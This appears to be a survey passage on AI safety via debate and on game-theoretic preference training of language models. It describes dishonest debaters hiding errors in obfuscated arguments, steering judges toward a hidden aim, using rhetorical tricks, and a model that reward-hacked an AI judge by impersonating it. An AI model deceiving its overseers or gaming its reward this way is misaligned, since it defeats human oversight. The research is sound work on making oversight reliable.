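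The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies will lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so lying is not a best response to a good opponent. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They treat the claim as empirical, and it may hold for some judges and subjects but not others. Developers would look for the equilibrium through self-play, training a model against copies of itself. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate.

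The number of debaters can also affect whether they tell the truth. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers debaters who take turns choosing between two answers. Each wants the judge to pick its answer, and slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. The judge goes with the majority, and the truth wins ties because it is slightly easier to support. With two debaters, if the first lies, the second can win alone by telling the truth, so both tell the truth. With three, if the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome and chooses the lie. The second therefore lies whatever the first does, and all three lie. In larger groups, the debaters likewise all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd.

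### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to study how far debate might extend the range of problems a judge can settle. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can settle problems in the class P. With one AI system supplying answers that the judge can check, it can settle problems in NP. Debate extends the range further because the verdict depends on whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, a debate in which both sides play optimally can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

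For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 100 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob can always win if Alice's total is false, but he cannot win if all her counts are true.

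The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation and the other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. For a computation with m logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

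These results assume that Bob knows where the error is. In the prime-counting debate, he has to know the true count for each half, which is roughly as hard as answering the original question. Optimal play therefore requires unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

With limited computation, Bob may know that Alice is wrong but be unable to show where. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were human. The researchers had changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers, but they could not stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument with an error that neither side could find.

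They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice by known methods. A quick test proves that it is not prime. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick some number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater could reliably say which only by factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further produces more claims with the same problem. Choosing among them at random almost always leads to a true claim, so the dishonest debater wins.

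The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument may also be long and need every one of its steps, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them is probably wrong. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, since almost all the steps in the dishonest argument are correct too. In the RSA case, the honest debater might expose the dishonest argument by explaining that factoring is a much harder problem than testing for primes. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and those arguments had no similar feature that would expose them.

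They also describe a general method, in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that supports its answer. The subclaim must be likely to be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater has probably collected several false premises, without either side knowing which they are.

When debaters have limited computation, lying can be a best response, because the opponent's best available reply does not refute the lie. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debated argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. The later protocols each use one of these conditions.

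### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the work that the honest side must do. It proves that the debater with the correct answer gets the larger expected payoff whatever the opponent does, even when that debater can use only strategies it can compute within a time limit. This requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then check every step, so Alice cannot hide an error behind a claim that is hard to examine.

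Some steps call for human judgments, which may vary from one occasion to the next. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version that allows for this:

1. Alice reports the probability that the next step comes out as "yes", given the steps so far.
2. Alice and Bob jointly generate a random number that neither controls, and it settles the step according to Alice's probability.
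3. Bob lets the debate continue, or stops it and disputes the probability.
4. If he stops it, the judge samples human judgments on that step alone. Alice loses if her probability was too far off, and wins otherwise.
5. If Bob never stops it, the last step gives the verdict.

The judge examines at most one step, and the number of samples does not grow with the length of the argument. But the constants are so large that the formula gives about 20 million samples even for an argument in which small errors in the steps do not add up to a larger error.

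The greater drawback is that Alice must write out the argument in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works before a reviewer raises any objection. An AI system might reach an answer quickly by its own methods when an argument that a person could check would be too long to write.

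### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own protocol, which first appeared in 2025, goes back to exploring one branch of the argument at a time. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The debate has d levels, q subclaims per level and a stability parameter ρ:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's estimate matches her answer.
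2. Alice says whether Bob's current estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the claim would hold, which counts as 1 or 0. If Alice said "too low", she receives this number minus Bob's estimate. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing.
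5. Alice picks a subclaim to examine. Bob's probability for it becomes the current estimate, and the process repeats from step 2 with stakes ρ times higher.
6. At the bottom, a human judgment replaces the random draw. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This implies the whole claim is false, which matches his opening estimate, so Alice can't catch him in an inconsistency. If she picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, which averages to zero, as does saying "too high". She therefore gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw, even though Bob never finds it.

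If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. She gains only slightly more by being honest, and the margin shrinks with each further level. Bob can undermine a true argument by casting a little doubt on each of its many parts. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are correlated. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The answers about a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims, one error can overturn it, so ρ is q.

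If Alice can answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable argument, she can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. This limit applies even if her argument is unstable. Instability can therefore make the protocol reject a true claim, but doesn't help Alice profit from a false one.

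A debate takes on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η² calls to strategies like Alice's, where n is the length of the question. For a fixed q, this can be far less computation than writing out the full argument, but the number of calls grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 with three studies that all agree and about 134 million with nine.

Bob needs to know Alice's strategy because the proof constructs his strategy from hers. It starts with a Bob who treats every combination of subclaims as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates so that the test no longer can. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, since each adjustment requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that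 a suitable Bob exists and is not too large, but training would have to find him some other way.

The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice, the prover, as leader. In every approximate equilibrium, Alice's average probability of answering correctly across the questions is above 1 − 5ε. The approximation must be very close. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, each player must be within about 0.0000024 of its best payoff, in a game whose last round is worth up to 1. Stable arguments that Alice can answer must also exist for all but a fraction of roughly 0.0000024 of the questions.

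### Making honesty a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses immediately if this sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice must defend it in the same way. After d levels, the judge checks a single claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

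The measure of sensitivity comes from the theory of computation and is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

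fbs = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in each sensitive block.

Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/fbs. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/fbs. He doesn't need to know which answers are false, so obfuscation does not help Alice.

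| Alice's argument about 99 papers | Errors needed to overturn it | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Most support the claim, and 66 do | 17 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| Most support the claim, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 must support the claim, and all do | 1 | 99 |

Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do better than the order of ρ^d if the only way to learn about human judgments is to ask for them. The judge who needed only 33 bits relied on Bob already knowing where the error was.

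An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate, whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her. Li and colleagues also call Bob's sampling rule dominant, but this is only approximately true. After enough debates, the rule almost certainly defeats a false claim, whatever Alice does. In a single debate, though, Bob could do better if he knew that Alice always hides her lie in the first subclaim. The guarantee covers each individual question, which improves on prover-estimator debate.

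Repeating the debate many times makes the result sensitive to the judge's errors. If one lost debate is enough to reject Alice's answer, a judge who errs at random in 1% of decisions would almost certainly reject an honest answer at least once in 3,070 debates. Allowing a few losses would not easily fix this, since the judge's errors could outnumber correct detections of a dishonest answer by ten to one.

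### What the guarantees mean for training

In a Nash equilibrium, honesty only has to be a best response to an opponent who also plays well. If Bob is still bad at exposing lies, Alice may learn to lie, so training has to improve both debaters together. In a Stackelberg equilibrium led by Alice, Bob has to adapt to her current strategy before her payoff becomes a useful training signal, and he has to adapt again whenever she changes it. If honesty is a dominant strategy, developers can train each debater against any opponent, because honesty is a best response to all of them.

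This is why Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to train for. They note that the estimator's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. They also say that training for dominance is much more stable in practice, but they report no experiment that tests this. A fixed target can also give a very weak training signal. In the example with five levels, honesty may raise Alice's chance of winning a debate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

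The equilibrium results also assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and Alice can make one of two arguments. One leads the judge to the correct verdict whatever Bob replies, while the other leads the judge to adopt Bob's reply. The debaters don't know the correct answer or which argument reliably leads to it.

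Against a perfect Alice, Bob would lose every round, so by the worst-case standard all his strategies are equally good. One of them is to agree with whatever Alice says. If Bob does this and Alice starts with the wrong answer and the useless argument, which happens a quarter of the time, she wins every round and never corrects herself. Lechner and colleagues fix this by judging Bob only on rounds that he could have won. In another of their examples, opposed debaters can answer half the questions wrongly even with this fix, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also show that if debaters would make at most m mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times m.

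### Honest debaters with a second aim

A debater can lead the judge to a correct verdict while also influencing what the judge believes about other questions. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with evidence chosen to hint at neglected maintenance as the cause, and the judge then forms a view about the cause even though nobody asked about it.

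In this model, a debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where Φ is its chance of winning, Ψ measures its success at a hidden aim, and λ is the weight it gives that aim. Even a small λ is a threat, because many strategies win about equally often and the hidden aim can determine which one the debater uses. This is an equilibrium selection problem in a game that otherwise works as intended.

Holland and colleagues apply the model to doubly-efficient debate. Alice holds a hidden bit of information, such as whether poor maintenance caused the damage. She raises each probability she reports by a small amount Δ if the bit is 1, and lowers it by Δ otherwise. The protocol has a precision setting D, which is at least 150. If Δ is below 1/(16D), an honest Bob almost never has grounds to stop the debate, and Alice's chance of winning changes by at most about 1.3 percentage points. Yet over T steps, the information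 the transcript reveals about the bit grows in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed fraction of the bit's total information.

At D = 150, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. Short arguments would therefore leak little this way. But in ordinary language, a debater has many more choices than how to round a probability, and the theorem doesn't measure those choices.

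As a partial remedy, Bob may also challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps, which can expose a bias too small to prove in one step. With W = 256, Alice wins at most 1 debate in 150 if she shifts her reports by 1/(16D), and at least 60% of debates if she reports without bias and has the right answer. A smaller bias still goes undetected, and a longer window gives the judge more work.

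### Experiments with human and model judges

In the only experiment in the original proposal, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and had it identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to choose the pixels. Results with written arguments have been less consistent. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that early tests on reading comprehension often found no gain over simple baselines. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This comparison favours debate because such an adviser misleads the judge by design.

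*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also accounts for what judges believed before the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant. When weaker language models were the judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvements to declines.

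Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue over who committed the crime in four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to anchor the judge. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

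Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so an average trick may be less effective. They instructed the debaters to use the tricks and did not test whether training would produce them. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this gap may come from differences between the stories. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, which suggests that instructions to judges might help.

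These experiments mostly test judges, not whether training leads debaters to be honest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closer, since it trains a model, again called Alice, on rewards from an AI judge. When Alice had no opponent, its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge and to declare problems flawed. When a second model argued against it, accuracy stayed at its peak. This supports debate as a training method, but a stable win rate would not show that the two models had reached an equilibrium, because both could still be changing their strategies at the same pace.

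## Training a language model as a game over pairwise preferences

Developers can also train a language model on a simpler game than debate. Two models answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is how often people prefer its answer to the other's.

### Why one score per answer is not enough

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give each answer y a score r(y), and training pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

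P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

Under this formula, the answer with the higher score wins more than half the time. So if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. Preferences that break this rule are intransitive.

Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. The scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives A the highest score, because A wins most often. The language model then learns to answer A every time, although raters prefer C to A 70% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons had been between A and C, C would have scored highest. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that reward models depend on their training data in this way. A preference model, which reads both answers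 and predicts how often people prefer the first, depends much less on that data.

A group can have intransitive preferences even if every member's preferences are transitive. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, which is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, barring exact ties, answers can be given scores that agree with every majority only if there is no such cycle.

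Raters with consistent rankings could not produce the first example. A consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three percentages could add up to at most 200. Here they add up to 220, so at least a fifth of the raters must have cyclic preferences themselves, perhaps because they notice different qualities in different pairs.

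### The preference game

Munos and colleagues' method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a preference model and then looks for the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a language model gives each possible answer to a prompt. The first player chooses π₁ to maximise, and the second chooses π₂ to minimise,

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − τ·KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + τ·KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

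The first term is the probability that a random person prefers the first policy's answer, averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model before this training, and τ sets the size of the penalty for moving away. The penalty keeps the policy near answers on which the preference model is likely to be accurate.

The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. With the penalty, it has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*. This policy satisfies the saddle-point condition

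J(π, π*) ≤ J(π*, π*) ≤ J(π*, π) for every policy π.

The middle term is 1/2 by symmetry. Without the penalty, J is the win rate, so the condition means that π* wins at least half the time against any other policy.

In the three-answer cycle without a penalty, the equilibrium plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. To check this, suppose a rival always gives the same answer:

| Rival's answer | Against A (1/7) | Against B (2/7) | Against C (4/7) | Rival's win rate |
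|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | (0.5 + 1.8 + 1.2)/7 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | (0.1 + 1.0 + 2.4)/7 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | (0.7 + 0.8 + 2.0)/7 = 0.5 |

Each answer wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium mixture, as does any mixture of the answers, so no rival can do better. The equilibrium chooses each answer with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B 90% of the time, which exceeds one half by 0.4. This is the largest of the three margins, so C is the most common answer.

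The penalty weakens the guarantee, because a rival that moves further from the reference model can win more than half the time. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium plays them about 28%, 20% and 52% of the time. A rival that always answers C beats the equilibrium about 54% of the time.

### The duality gap and two kinds of convergence

The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from equilibrium:

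gap(π) = max J(π₁, π) − min J(π, π₂),

where the maximum runs over all policies π₁ and the minimum over all policies π₂. It is zero at equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Without the penalty, it equals twice the best rival's win rate, minus 1.

| Policy | Best rival | Rival's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always C | 70% | 0.40 |
| Always B | Always A | 90% | 0.80 |
| Always C | Always B | 60% | 0.20 |
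| Each answer 1/3 of the time | Always A | 57% | 0.13 |
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | None does better than even | 50% | 0 |

Cai and colleagues describe a small duality gap as a formal certificate of approximate alignment. But nobody can search through every possible rival to a real language model, and testing against a few trained rivals gives only a lower bound on the gap.

Training may never settle on the equilibrium. If each new policy is a best response to the previous one, a model that starts with A moves to C, then to B, then back to A. In an older method called fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all past policies. That average converges to the equilibrium, though the latest policy may keep switching. To use the average, a developer would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each prompt, which is expensive with large models. Researchers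 therefore want last-iterate convergence, where the final policy approaches the equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, achieves this for the game with the penalty. At each step, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference model. After T steps, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, which a neural network can only approximate.

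In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that, without the penalty, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium after an initial phase, provided some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. The three-answer cycle meets this condition, but a prompt with one answer that beats all the others does not, because its equilibrium puts all the probability on that answer.

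These results mostly leave open how many human judgments training needs. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard iterative method can need exponentially many samples as τ shrinks, because the model rarely produces some informative answers and so learns little about them. In the paper's worst case with τ = 0.01, there is at least an even chance that the duality gap is still large after nine billion samples. At τ = 0.1, the same formula gives almost no lower limit on the samples needed. The paper proposes a method that removes the exponential dependence by sampling from rivals that expose poorly explored parts of the game. A practical version, tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, consistently did better than the other methods tested with the same amount of computation.

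### Results with language models

In Munos and colleagues' original experiment on summarising text, the best Nash-MD model beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons, as judged by Google's PaLM 2. They caution that this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, since RLHF relied on a reward model and Nash-MD on a preference model. The choice of training opponent also mattered. A model trained only to beat the fixed reference model did so 94% of the time, but won 15% of comparisons with the RLHF model.

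*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reports that one trained model had a lower win rate against the reference model than another, yet consistently beat the other in direct comparisons. No single score per model could produce this pattern. The judge was a small language model standing in for human preferences, so the result doesn't show that people would judge the same way.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, a method from 2024. In each round, the model gives five answers to a prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores these and one answer of its own from 0 to 6. Pairs of answers whose scores differ enough become training data. The table compares the method's win rates against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length, with those of ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons.

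| Model | Before training | Fixed comparisons | Three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization | Average answer length, before and after the three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% | 2,237 and 3,786 characters |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% | 1,375 and 7,506 characters |

These are large gains, but GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, and judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. The experiments date from 2024, and each configuration was run only once. Removing GPT-4o's answers from the training data was one of three changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, so some of the improvement probably came from learning from a stronger model.

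It is also unclear how much the game contributed to the results. In theory, the method's average policy converges to the equilibrium, but Tsai and colleagues note that the practical version lacks this guarantee. The practical version gives each answer a single score, so the training pairs it builds for a prompt in any one round can't contain a cycle. The results therefore support repeated training with a strong teacher, but don't show that the method handles intransitive preferences.

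### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues find a cycle about 6% of the time when there are three answers and the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings are chosen at random. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, even with only three raters. This second result assumes that raters draw their rankings independently and that no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than another. Real raters agree that many possible answers are bad, and a cycle among bad answers doesn't affect which answer is best.

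Some cycles may also be mistakes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found intransitive judgments in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with a stronger judge than with a weaker one. If the preference model has learned a judge's errors, they will affect the equilibrium just as real preferences do.

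### Majorities and minorities

A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. If one exists, the equilibrium without the penalty always gives it, a property called Condorcet consistency. RLHF lacks this property. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other three rank them Z, X, Y. The equilibrium gives Z, which beats each of the others by three to two, while RLHF gives X, which has the best average rank. Z isn't obviously the better choice, because everyone ranks X first or second and two raters rank Z last.

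Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three answers. All of them come from the Smith set, the smallest set of answers that each beat every answer outside it. Mixing can make the model less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes can make an RLHF model switch entirely from one answer to another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change.

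Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which payoffs preserve these properties. Let t be the share of people who prefer the first answer, and let the payoff be Ψ(t) instead of t. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium stays within the Smith set exactly when

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2.

A preference model can therefore overestimate or underestimate the size of a majority without harm, as long as it correctly predicts which answer the majority prefers and its predictions stay consistent when the two answers are swapped. Several preference models in use don't guarantee this consistency.

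This robustness disadvantages people with minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium gives the majority's answer every time, whereas a preference-matching policy would give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on the relative target probabilities of two answers can make such a policy the unique equilibrium in general. A payoff that also depends on the total number of possible answers can, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. A modified form of RLHF can achieve preference matching when the Bradley–Terry model holds, so the game has no advantage here.

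### What a 50% win rate can mean

Nash learning can represent intransitive preferences because its preference model can store any pattern of win rates. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this makes optimisation more complex. But a win rate still reduces each comparison to one number, and very different situations can produce the same number.

When two answers each win half the time, the game has the same payoffs whether people are indifferent between them, find them incomparable, or disagree about which is better. If people are indifferent, either answer will do. If they find the answers incomparable, for instance because one is kinder and the other more candid, and choose only because the form requires a choice, it might be better to offer both or ask the user what matters. If half firmly prefer one answer and half the other, that is a reason to give different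 people different answers.

Raters could supply some of the missing information. The small-improvement test can detect indifference here too. If the split stays near 50% after one answer is slightly improved, asking the same raters again may help, since raters who disagree with each other should repeat their choices, while a rater who finds the answers incomparable may not. Raters could also report incomparability directly, which would avoid misleading forced choices that can make them look irrational to an assistant. The game would then need a payoff for "neither", or vector payoffs that keep kindness and candour separate.

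Cycles in pairwise preferences are also ambiguous. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's apparently incoherent choices can come from a mixture of several coherent rankings. A preference model trained on such choices would learn the cycle but not the rankings that produced it.

The guarantee also covers only average performance. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the aim as a policy that wins "on average" against any opponent. Such a policy can still lose nearly every comparison on one kind of prompt or among one group of people.

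### Populations of models

*LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to many language models that compete for attention on social media. Each model chooses how much weight to give each human group's views. Its payoff rises with the size of the groups it reflects, and falls if it mixes conflicting views or resembles the other models. Restricting strategies to these weights makes the equilibrium much easier to compute than if each model could choose any text. When every group receives some weight, the equilibrium has an exact formula.

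In some equilibria, every model ignores the same group. Suppose five models choose between groups that make up 80% and 20% of the population. With only two groups, the penalty for mixing views is the same whatever a model chooses. A model that moves all its weight from the large group to the small one loses 0.6 times the reward for audience size and avoids at most 4 times the penalty for resembling another model. If the reward is more than about 6.7 times that penalty, all five models serve only the large group, however well each could represent the small one. A platform could change this outcome by rewarding audience size less or penalising similarity more.

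## Games whose players cannot rank every outcome

Vector payoffs, unlike a single win rate, can represent two outcomes that a player finds incomparable. Games with such payoffs still have equilibria, but these provide weaker predictions and guarantees than equilibria in ordinary games. The problem applies to AI agents as well as people, since some researchers propose designing agents with incomplete preferences so that they accept shutdown.

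### Equilibrium without a full ranking

As with the AI assistants earlier, when a player can't compare some outcomes, a strategy may not be at least as good as every alternative even if no alternative is strictly better. The usual definition of Nash equilibrium makes only the weaker requirement, that no player can reach an outcome it strictly prefers by changing only its own strategy. A player strictly prefers x to y if it finds x at least as good as y but doesn't find y at least as good as x.

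Even a very small game can have no equilibrium under the stronger requirement. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2025) gives the example of a single player choosing between two incomparable outcomes. Neither outcome is at least as good as the other, so neither choice meets the stronger requirement. Both choices are equilibria under the weaker one.

With vector payoffs, a player strictly prefers one outcome to another if the first is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Suppose two robots share a warehouse, and each can drive fast or safely. The game is the same for both robots, so the table shows only a robot's own payoff, with speed first and safety second.

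| | Other robot drives fast | Other robot drives safely |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive fast** | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| **Drive safely** | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |

Suppose two robots each choose whether to drive fast or slowly. Driving fast increases a robot's speed but reduces its safety, whatever the other robot does. If the robots have no way to weigh speed against safety, neither ever strictly prefers to switch, so all four combinations of choices are equilibria.

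Suppose both robots put a weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety. Against a fast robot, driving fast is worth 2w and driving safely is worth 1 − w. Against a safe robot, driving fast is worth 1 + 2w and driving safely is worth 3 − 2w.

| Weight on speed | What each robot does | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Driving safely is dominant | Both safe |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Each does best by copying the other | Both fast, and both safe |
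| Above 1/2 | Driving fast is dominant | Both fast |

The weight w also determines whether both robots would be better off driving safely. At w = 0.6, both drive fast and get 1.2 each, but they would get 1.8 each if both drove safely, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When w is above 3/4, each robot prefers the outcome where both drive fast to the one where both drive safely. A designer who picks a weight just to simplify the problem therefore also chooses which game the robots play.

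### Completions and weights

Each weight gives one completion of a robot's preferences, and the two robots may have different weights. If one robot puts 0.6 on speed and the other puts 0.2, then in the only equilibrium the first drives fast and the second drives safely. Each of the original game's four equilibria is therefore an equilibrium of some weighted game.

Lloyd Shapley found this connection in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (1959). According to *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (Hamel and Löhne, 2017), he had in mind payoffs such as men, ships and money, whose relative values nobody can establish. In Shapley's games, whatever one player gains on each component, the other loses. He showed that the mixed-strategy equilibria of these games are the equilibria of ordinary games in which each player's payoff is a weighted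 sum of the components, using that player's own positive weights. The ordinary games need not be zero-sum. If one player cares mostly about ships and the other mostly about money, both can gain by trading one for the other.

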